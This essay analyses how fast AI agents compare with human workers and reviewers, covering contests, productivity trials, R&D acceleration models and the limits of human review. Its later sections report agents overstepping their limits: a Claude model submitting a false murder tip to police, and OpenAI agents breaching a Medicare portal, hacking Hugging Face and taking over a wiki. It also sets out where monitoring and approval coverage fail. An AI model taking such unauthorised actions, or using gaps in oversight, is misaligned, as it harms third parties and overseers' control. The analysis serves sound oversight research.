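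At the 2025 World Tour Finals, an OpenAI model worked on its own for ten hours under the same rules as the human finalists. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho, won by about 9.5%, and the model came second. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* gives the scores as roughly 1.81 trillion points to 1.65 trillion. Heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* reports that Dębiak had once worked for OpenAI.

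TheContest went much like RE-Bench. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* describes how the model started strongly, briefly lost the lead, regained it, and then lost it for good near the end. The model might well have won a contest half as long. But one contest can't establish a pattern, and Dębiak's skill may have mattered more than the length. He was also exhausted by the end and described himself as "barely alive". People gain from more time only while they can stay alert, so a 20-hour contest without a break might have favoured the model again.

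Heuristic contests last from four hours to two weeks and usually attract about 1,000 programmers, according to the Japanese company Sakana AI, whose agent won a four-hour contest in December 2025.

OpenAI returned to the finals in 2026, this time for an exhibition match in the Algorithm Division, where competitors solve several separate problems and each solution is either right or wrong. OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that no human solved problem C or E.

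This contest required finding correct algorithms, which is a different task from improving a score for ten hours, as in the contest that Dębiak won. On its way to winning, the system solved the first three problems quickly, as it had in tests on earlier contests, where it usually finished everything in under an hour. After two hours it had made several failed attempts at the other two problems, but it solved problem D after about three hours and problem E later still. Dębiak, who was following the match, commented that AI systems used to find a solution quickly or not at all, and that this was no longer true.

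The system consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small program for using more computing power during the contest. Both sides had the same amount of time, but their costs were not equal. OpenAI researcher Borys Minaiev told The Decoder that the company's systems could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier. A better model produced this improvement, which was much larger than any plausible increase in time or computing power would have produced.

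### Experienced developers working with AI

In RE-Bench and at AtCoder, people and AI worked separately. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested what happens when experts can use AI as a partner. The METR study included 16 developers of large open-source projects, who had worked on their project for an average of five years. They listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug, and METR used a virtual coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

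The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown is probably real but its size is uncertain. The developers had expected the opposite, and they still believed afterwards that AI had made them faster. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the figures would be:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
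| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Measured | 119 |

The AI wrote code far faster than the developers could, but writing was only part of the work. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. They also knew their projects extremely well, so they needed little information from the AI, and it lacked much of their unwritten knowledge. The projects had high standards and another developer usually reviewed the finished code, so a quick but sloppy solution saved no time. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed.

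People who work with a fast partner seem to judge the speed of the work by how quickly the partner responds or how little effort they spend themselves. Like the developers in this trial, they can be wrong even about whether they save time. Surveys that ask programmers how much faster AI makes them are therefore weak evidence of how much time it saves.

Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI than without it, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more (METR, 2026). The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

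METR doesn't trust these figures, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take the developer 20 hours alone.

An experiment can miss most of the time AI saves if developers leave out even a few of the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to about 18, a saving of 52%. If the developer leaves out the long task, the experiment measures a saving of only 10%.

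Something similar may have affected the first trial. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he had not submitted tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, or large, open-ended tasks where the gain from AI might have been bigger. The 19% slowdown is still a fair measurement for the tasks the developers submitted, but it may not apply to the rest of their work.

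Time was also hard to measure in the second trial, because developers who work on something else while an agent runs find it hard to say how long the first task took them. They may finish two tasks in the time of one, even though neither gets done sooner. In the Stanford group's formula, the agent's work no longer uses many of the human's minutes.

To avoid these problems, METR has since given everyone the same task, in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). People had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a language model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so the better model helped about as much as having 1.8 times as long to work. This was a pilot with a single task, and it compared two AI models, so it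 didn't measure how long an expert would need without AI. A program's speed is also easy to measure, unlike most of what the open-source developers did.

### What a few dollars buy in theoretical physics

By late 2026, the best models could do some expert work at least as well as people, and do it faster and more cheaply. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in many areas of theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a leading expert in the right field up to about a day, and an expert in a neighbouring field considerably longer. Each has a numerical answer that is hard to guess.

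The agents could search the web and write programs, and they had eight hours for most problems. Nobody gave them hints. The costs below follow from the published totals, using list prices for GLM:

| Agent | Correct out of 50 | Cost per problem | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $2.33 | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $4.81 | $5.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $1.90 | $2.79 |
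| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | $0.75 | $1.39 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | $6.23 | $14.84 |

If an expert's time costs $100 an hour, an eight-hour calculation costs $800, more than 300 times what Astra's costs. Each agent attempted the set only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance. Even so, Astra's true success rate on problems like these is very probably above 89%.

DeepSeek is the cheapest per correct answer, but only for someone who already knows which 27 of its 50 answers are correct. A physicist who doesn't would have to check all 50, and checking one could easily cost more than the $1.58 saved by not using Astra. Combining the agents wouldn't produce more correct answers than Astra alone, because Astra solved every problem that any other agent solved.

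Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when they checked with the experts, they found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. It is hard to score a model reliably when it makes fewer errors than the people who write the answer key.

The only problem no agent solved was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. Solving it depends partly on interpreting the question loosely, which the paper defends as something researchers sometimes have to do.

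The problems also suit AI because most extend a known result with known methods, and the experts had already turned each one into a precise question. Larger pieces of work take longer and cost more. On the end-to-end research tasks in *FrontierPhysics* (2026), Astra at its highest setting averaged 1.73 hours and $26.91 per task. Half of its runs took about an hour or less, but one in twenty took more than five hours.

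A cheaper model isn't necessarily much faster. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, averaged 1.04 hours and 68 cents at its highest setting. Astra cost about 40 times as much but took only 1.7 times as long. Someone who chooses the small model can afford many more attempts but won't get any one result much sooner.

### The classification of finite simple groups

In a much larger project, the company Axiom Math translated the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups into Lean. Checking a proof in Lean takes almost no effort because a computer can check every logical step. The classification lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens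 of AI agents and finished the translation in 24 days.

The result has about 43.1 million lines, produced at a rate of 1.8 million a day, or more than 1,200 a minute. Reading it all at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take more than four years. Nobody has to read it all, because Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, rejects any step that doesn't follow. People mainly have to check that the final statement and its definitions mean what mathematicians intend.

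The work was also unusually easy to divide. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Axiom gave the agents a blueprint setting out the intermediate results in advance, and that the finished proof has 2.05 million separate declarations. Once the statement of a lemma is fixed, one agent can prove it while another uses it in a later part of the proof. Very little of the job had to run in sequence, so by Amdahl's law dozens of agents could save a great deal of time.

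People had done the hardest part decades earlier, when they found the proof. But the agents and staff had to depart from the published arguments in 34 noteworthy places. The most serious problem was in the proof of a result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which needed a different argument. Human reviewers had missed such problems for years. The project also had 31 named human contributors, so it doesn't show what agents could have done in 24 days without direction.

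### Work that a machine can check and work that needs judgement

Lean can reject a faulty proof, AtCoder's judging program can reject a wrong solution, and a timer can show which of two versions of a training program is faster. No such test exists for whether a research question is worth asking or whether a report has drawn the right conclusion from its data, so someone has to judge. Whether speed or quality is worth more can depend on how much time and effort that judging takes.

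Suppose an attempt costs a, checking it costs c, and it succeeds with probability p. If attempts are independent and the check is always right, the average cost of one accepted result is

cost = (a + c) / p

Take a weak agent that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, and a strong one that costs $10 and succeeds 80% of the time:

| Cost of each check | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
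| $0 | $5 | $12.50 |
| $2 | $15 | $15 |
| $50 | $255 | $75 |

The weak agent costs less than the strong one if checking is free. But if an expert paid $100 an hour has to spend half an hour checking each attempt, the weak agent costs more than three times as much. The same calculation applies to time, so a fast agent can lose its lead when a person has to check everything it produces.

AI agents are also easier to train on checkable work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, has driven much of the progress in programming and mathematics because a computer can do the scoring. Choosing a research direction is harder to score because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

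The results on judgement are weaker. For its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

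These results are harder to interpret than a timed score, because an outside expert might also fail to design a test that METR's staff find useful. The staff know what they already have and what they need next. Some of the gap may therefore come from missing background knowledge, which an employer could supply, rather than poor judgement.

The physicists' experience suggests that at least part of it is judgement. When Chandra and colleagues asked agents for new research problems, they found that the agents concentrated on details that people would find uninteresting. Good researchers who get stuck often switch to a simpler problem that is just as interesting, but the agents weren't good at this. Chandra and colleagues present these as impressions that they could not measure. Similarly, despite Mythos 5.2's strong results on checkable tasks, METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully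 automate AI research and development.

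## What faster workers add to a research project

Researchers in a laboratory choose questions, run experiments on a limited number of chips, wait for the results and decide what to try next. An agent that writes code fifty times as fast as a person still waits just as long for a model to train. The laboratory therefore speeds up by less than its individual workers do, but estimates of how much less vary widely.

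### Three companies with the same computing power

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approached the question in 2025 by imagining three AI companies. All three use the same total amount of computing power, but they differ in their staff and in how long the staff have to work:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
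| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Researchers | none above the median | a normal mix | all world-class |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp's AI researchers match the best humans and work fifty times as fast, including the gain from working around the clock.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match all of SlowCorp's algorithmic progress, which means finding ways to get better models from the same computing power. By that guess, NormalCorp progresses at least ten times as fast as SlowCorp. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp again multiplies the working time by fifty and improves the staff, so it should help about as much. They conclude that AutomatedCorp would progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and probably about twenty times.

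Extra people help less and less, so the staff must grow fivefold in the first step but fiftyfold in the second for a similar gain. If the value of a workforce rises with its size to the power 0.7 at first and 0.3 later, the first step multiplies that value by 3.1 and the second by 3.2.

Someone who expects little from AutomatedCorp has to explain why more working time helps so much up to the human level and so little beyond it. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times slower than we do and whose researchers are only as good as our median ones. To these aliens, a company like our NormalCorp would look like AutomatedCorp. They could argue that faster workers would hardly help because experiments limit progress, but they would be wrong if SlowCorp really is much slower than NormalCorp. Unless we have a specific reason to think returns fall sharply at our speed, we should expect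 going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp to help about as much as going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp.

This is an argument for consistency rather than a measurement. The tenfold figure for SlowCorp is a guess, and a reader who thinks SlowCorp would be only three times slower should expect about a threefold gain from AutomatedCorp.

### Laboratories adapted to their present staff

SlowCorp may look so bad partly because it is a modern laboratory working under limits it wasn't built for. It would have about 625,000 chips per researcher and couldn't complete an ordinary large training run, which takes longer than a week. A company that had always worked under these limits would have designed training runs that finish in a day and automated much of the work of choosing and comparing experiments. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by less, so the same reasoning would predict a smaller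 gain for AutomatedCorp.

Greenblatt and Lifland reply that AI researchers have already coped with enormous changes in the mix of labour and computing. The computing power available to these researchers grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025, so today's mix is probably not special. This only partly answers the objection, because the growth took more than a decade and laboratories changed their methods along the way. AutomatedCorp would have to change its methods too, though its researchers would have about four years of working time in each calendar month to do so.

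They concede two other differences between the steps, both of which suggest that the second would help less than the first. People need a while to get started on anything, so a year may be worth more than fifty separate weeks. The best researchers may also matter much more than typical ones, and SlowCorp loses its best people, while AutomatedCorp mainly gets many more of a kind that NormalCorp already has.

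### Waiting for experiments

A formula by Greenblatt, published in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, shows how much depends on computing power:

software progress ∝ (staff speed)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If everyone works fifty times as fast but the number of chips stays the same, software progress speeds up by 50^0.55, or 8.6 times. AutomatedCorp's larger staff has the same effect as making everyone another 3.2 times as fast, which raises the speedup to 160^0.55, or about 16, before counting the better researchers. That is close to the estimate of twenty, but the exponent is uncertain. Greenblatt considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give speedups from about 5 to 35. He also trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold, and this calculation exceeds that limit.

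Researchers who run such experiments mostly expected less. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies, in March 2024, to imagine that thirty digital copies replaced each of their colleagues and that every copy thought thirty times as fast. Computing power for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate. Their estimates for longer periods were:

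| Researcher | Normal time for the progress | Time with AI staff | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 4–5 years | 2–2.5× |
| 2 | 5 years | 1.5 years | 3.3× |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20× |
| 4 | 10 years | 3–4 years | 2.5–3.3× |
| 5 | 10 years | 1–2 years | 5–10× |

The middle estimate is that 900 times as much thinking would make progress 3.3 times as fast. Greenblatt's formula, with the same allowance for a larger staff, gives about 11 times. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the researchers had to allow for ideas getting harder to find over several years, which the formula doesn't do. Researcher 4 expected the first three years of progress to come ten times as fast. The sample is also very small, with only five people, all from the interviewers' own networks.

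Most of the researchers said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. They disagreed more about how much time better decisions could save. Researcher 3 thought that assigning people and chips to the right projects could speed up a whole project by 10 to 100 times, while researcher 5 put the gain at 5%. Researcher 3's estimate implies that laboratories now waste most of their computing power on poorly chosen work. In researcher 5's view, competent people already choose about as well as the noisy results allow.

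Small experiments would gain the most from faster workers, because writing the code takes longer than running it. But their results may not hold for large models. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-2. If many important ideas work only at large scale, fast workers will still have to wait for large training runs to find them.

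### Extra workers who repeat each other

A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, but a research project may not, because a second team that discovers the same thing as the first adds almost nothing. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) models useful research as depending on whichever is scarcer: the total supply of researchers and computing, or the "parallelization technology" that lets them divide the work and share and combine results. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is one example of this technology.

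Standard growth models assume that adding enough researchers can make progress as fast as you like. In Trammell's model, today's tools can support only a limited number of researchers at once, and the effect of automating research depends on how quickly that limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of researchers, progress keeps accelerating, as in the standard models. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but later. If it rises just fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may cause only a one-time increase in the growth rate.

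Copies of one AI model also tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But AI researchers can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so switching from human to AI staff could bring a large one-time improvement in coordination.

This objection weakens the slow-corporation argument less than it seems to, because most of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from serial speed. Even if the 196,000 extra workers contributed nothing, the formula would still give a factor of 8.6. But experiments also have steps that must run in sequence, which more chips don't shorten.

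Nobody has good measurements of the limit on parallel research. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model faster, and finding the point where extra agents mostly duplicate work. The test would have to run for a fixed period, to separate the effect of duplication from the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

Lasting gains can also be much smaller than the first jump. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* assumes that computing power keeps growing steadily after automation and that AI improving AI doesn't lead to runaway acceleration. With his quick best guesses, software progress becomes 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress and growth in computing power for the other half, overall AI progress becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 3.3, or about 2.1 times as fast.

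### How much AI sped up Anthropic in 2026

By late 2026, METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

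The estimate depends on the method. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. The index mostly covers tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't check METR's main reasons for giving AI most of the credit, because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

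Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was under 4%.

Anthropic's staff must have sped up by a factor of more than 1.7, because faster staff don't add chips. Greenblatt attributes two thirds of AI progress to software and a third to growth in computing power for training. If staff work x times as fast, overall progress is then ⅔ × x^0.55 + ⅓ times as fast.

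Several estimates of x range from 1.7 to about 12. In August, the AI Futures Project cited a private estimate of 1.7 from Greenblatt and an April staff survey that averaged 4. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and all other work stays the same, a standard economic model gives a speed-up of 8^0.5, or 2.8. Kwa lowered this to about 2.5 because AI may write longer code for the same purpose, or code that nobody much needs. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12.

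| Staff speed-up | Basis | Implied overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | Greenblatt's private estimate | 1.2× |
| 2.5× | Kwa, from code output | 1.4× |
| 3.7× | needed to match Lifland and colleagues | 1.7× |
| 4× | staff survey, April | 1.8× |
| 12× | informal staff reports, autumn | 2.9× |

Models improved during the year, so the later figures should be higher. Even so, a speed-up of 12 implies much faster progress than METR measured. Staff may overestimate their own gains, as the open-source developers in METR's 2025 trial did. Another explanation, from Cotra, is that faster research uses up easy ideas sooner, so staff must keep getting faster just to maintain the new pace. She estimates that Anthropic might now need a staff speed-up of about 10 to keep overall progress at twice the old rate.

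Extra chips could explain part of the acceleration. METR was confident that it didn't come from faster growth in computing power for training, but experiments need computing power too. In Greenblatt's formula, staff must work 3.5 times as fast to double software progress if experiments get no extra chips, but only twice as fast if the chips double as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that faster researchers gave Anthropic a strong reason to buy more computing power for experiments. Counting the added computing power separately would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

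The results count against the strongest claims about bottlenecks. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that progress roughly doubled before computing power held it back, which some economists had thought impossible. But a doubling is far from the roughly twentyfold gain that Greenblatt and Lifland expect at AutomatedCorp, and a bottleneck could still appear in between. Anthropic was also very different from AutomatedCorp. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, so people still had a lot to do.

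### What a human step costs

Amdahl's law also applies when fast agents have to wait for people. If people keep a share h of the original working time and agents do the rest s times as fast, it becomes

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If a project used to take 100 days, including 5 days for people to check the plan and the results, agents that are 50 times as fast would finish the other 95 days of work in 1.9 days. The checks would still take 5 days, so the project would take 6.9 days, about 14.5 times as fast as before. No matter how fast the agents become, the project can't run more than 20 times as fast as before.

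| Human share of original time | Agents 10 times as fast | Agents 50 times as fast | Agents 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10× | 50× | 1,000× |
| 1% | 9.2× | 34× | 91× |
| 5% | 6.9× | 14.5× | 19.6× |
| 20% | 3.6× | 4.6× | 5.0× |

When people did all the work, dropping the checks would have saved 5% of the time. With the faster agents it saves 72%, although the checks take as long as before. Doubling the agents' speed shortens the project only from 6.9 days to just under 6, while halving the time spent on checks shortens it to 4.4. A competitor that skips the checks finishes in 1.9 days. Each improvement in the agents therefore increases the share of time that dropping the human checks would save, even if people do them as well as ever.

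Amdahl's law counts the checking step only as a delay and leaves out the errors it prevents. Those errors hardly matter if everyone can see that a project has failed and it can simply be restarted. An unchecked project takes 1.9 days per attempt, so the checks would save time on average only if more than 72% of unchecked attempts failed.

The answer changes when an error does a lot of damage or is hard to see. Suppose an undetected flawed result sets the laboratory back 100 days because later projects build on it. Five days of checking then save as much time as they take, on average, if they lower the chance of such an error by 5 percentage points. Some errors also do harm that doesn't show up in the schedule, as when a safety test wrongly clears a dangerous model. A laboratory can measure the delay from checking directly, but to judge the benefit, it has to estimate how often checks catch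 errors and how much harm those errors would have done.

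## Human review of AI agents faster than their reviewers

How often a check catches an error depends on how much of the work the checker sees. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent takes 600 actions an hour, such as editing a file or opening a web page. A person can review 60 of them, so review coverage, the share of actions that someone checks, is 10%. If the reviewer recognises a bad action 70% of the time, the chance of catching any particular one is 0.1 × 0.7, or 7%. A fault that spreads over ten actions gives the reviewer more chances, and the probability of catching it is

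1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%

The person could instead approve every action before the agent takes it. The chance of stopping a single bad action then rises to 70%, and a ten-action fault almost never gets through. But the agent has to wait for approval, so it takes only 60 actions an hour, a tenth of its former output. Skimming all 600 actions at six seconds each would keep the agent's speed but make the review worse. For people playing chess against Leela, a tenfold cut in thinking time lowers performance by roughly 430 Elo points, though the effect on reviewing may be larger or smaller.

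### Repeated faults and single irreversible actions

The figure of 52% assumes that the ten chances are independent, but a reviewer who misses a fault because they don't understand it will probably miss it again. Suppose the reviewer always recognises 70% of the kinds of fault and never recognises the other 30%. The chance of catching a single bad action is still 7%, but the chance of catching a ten-action fault falls from 52% to 0.7 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or 46%. Requiring approval for every action would then stop only 70% of the ten-action faults.

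The choice of actions to review matters even more. If the ten bad actions follow one another, someone who reads 60 actions in a row and skips the other 540 will usually see either all ten or none, and the chance of catching the fault drops to about 11%. Picking actions at random from the whole hour avoids this, but an action is harder to judge without the ones that led up to it, so the reviewer would probably recognise fewer than 70% of the bad ones.

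Some faults consist of one action that nobody can undo, such as sending a message or deleting the only copy of a file. A random sample has a 7% chance of including and recognising it, and by then the harm has happened. If only five of the 600 actions are irreversible and the agent can tell which they are, the person can approve those five in advance and sample the rest:

| Use of the reviewer's time | Stops a single irreversible bad action | Catches a ten-action fault | Agent's actions per hour |
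|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0% (notices 7% afterwards) | 52% | 600 |
| Approve everything | 70% | almost 100% | 60 |
| Approve five, sample the rest | 70% | about 50% | about 550 |

The favorable result in the last row assumes that the person answers each request within a minute. If the agent has to wait half an hour for each answer, its output falls to about 170 actions an hour, although the person does no more work.

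### How people approve agents' actions

Anthropic reports in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic warns that so much clicking leads people to stop paying close attention. The approval rate alone can't show this, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. A better test would be to add some requests that users should refuse and count how many they approve, much as airports test screeners by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images.

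Many people stop approving individual actions. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have watched the agent instead of approving each action, and stepped in when something looked wrong. They may also have given the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often. Interrupting works only if someone is watching and the agent is slow enough for them to react.

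Reviewers can be much stricter. The open-source developers in METR's 2025 trial rejected more than half of the AI's suggestions, but they were judging whether code was good enough for their own projects, which is a higher standard than whether a command is safe to run.

Hurry makes approval less reliable, even when good advice is available. In the second Deception Chess game, a beginner who had good advice reviewed the losing move in a hurry and approved it. One game is only an anecdote, but it shows a problem that higher review coverage would obscure, because the losing move would count as reviewed.

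### Late detection and late disclosure

On 18 July 2026, a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The model was supposed to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists this among several kinds of unintended behaviour and describes their real-world impact as minimal.

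Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, according to TechCrunch, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), or on 8 October, according to Anthropic's own report. Almost all of the delay was therefore the 72 days it took anyone to notice the tip. An agent that took 600 actions an hour without a break would take about a million in that time.

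The police called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The delay therefore did little harm, but Anthropic had no part in stopping the tip.

OpenAI was slow both to record its Medicare incident and to report it. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from Australian parliamentary documents. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed the agency responsible, Services Australia, on 10 September.

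| Incident | From the action to its detection | From detection to notice |
|---|---|---|
| False police tip | 72 days | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | at most 54 days | at least 29 days |

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, but later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay in the table but not the second, because OpenAI already knew about the incident by then.

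The people who received the warning were slow as well. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, so they first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. Each organisation that has to respond to an agent's actions adds to the delay, because its staff work limited hours and take weekends off.

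Two other OpenAI incidents more clearly separate late detection from failure to disclose. In July, OpenAI was late to detect an agent that spent days breaking into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to people familiar with the investigation, OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained the threat, and iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* puts the delay at a week. In the other incident, OpenAI did not disclose that a swarm of agents had taken over a German wiki, though staff had known for weeks. It confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, as Nolan (2026) described in Fortune.

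We can't use these cases to estimate how long detection usually takes. We know about them only because somebody eventually found them, and any cases still undetected would have longer delays.

### Approval only for consequential actions

The best argument for requiring approval only for consequential actions is that they are rare. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At 600 actions an hour, that is about five, the number assumed in the table above, so a reviewer could spend up to twelve minutes on each. However, the estimate relies on a model to classify the actions, and the figure for any one agent could be very different.

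Someone also has to decide in advance which actions count as consequential. In the Philadelphia case, Claude's instructions had a sensible-sounding list of barred actions: logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions. But Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's explanation that it "did not rule out form submissions". An approval system built from the same list would have let the tip through without human review.

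A broader rule, such as asking before sending anything to an outside website, would have covered the tip. It would also produce many more requests, mostly for harmless searches, and reviewers who approve those all day may approve the next one out of habit. The rule has to be narrow enough to keep the reviewer's attention but wide enough to include actions nobody anticipated, and it becomes harder to do both as the agent's tasks become more varied.

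### Sampling and review by other models

Random sampling is good at estimating how often an agent does something wrong. Suppose a reviewer checks 3,000 randomly chosen actions, which takes 50 hours at the earlier rate, and finds nothing bad. Even if the reviewer would recognise every bad action, this shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one action in 1,000 is bad. An agent that takes 600 actions an hour could still take 14 bad ones a day. Sampling can therefore rule out a common fault with fairly little reviewing, but showing that a serious fault is rare enough would take far more than 50 hours of clean results.

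Other AI models can review much more than people can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. An automatic scan of about 481 million transcripts, which record what a model did, found 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. A person who read one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the 9.2 million and about 4,000 years to read all 481 million.

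The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity. Finding known incidents is a fairly weak test, because the people who designed the search knew what they looked like. Nineteen days after publishing this result, Anthropic discovered the police tip from July. It regards the tip as much less serious, so the discovery doesn't contradict the result, but it shows how much a finding of no new serious incidents depends on what the reviewers were looking for.

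An earlier, smaller search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. One of those transcripts contained an incident from January 2026, which Anthropic didn't find until August. Claude may have judged everything it saw correctly, but nobody had given it that transcript, so high coverage can be misleading when the collection is incomplete.

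All of these searches took place after the agents had acted. Anthropic has also built a classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious, to work in real time. It looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it blocks any action it flags, ends the task and alerts a person. This gives complete coverage of one kind of danger without making the agent wait for a human, who sees only the flagged cases.

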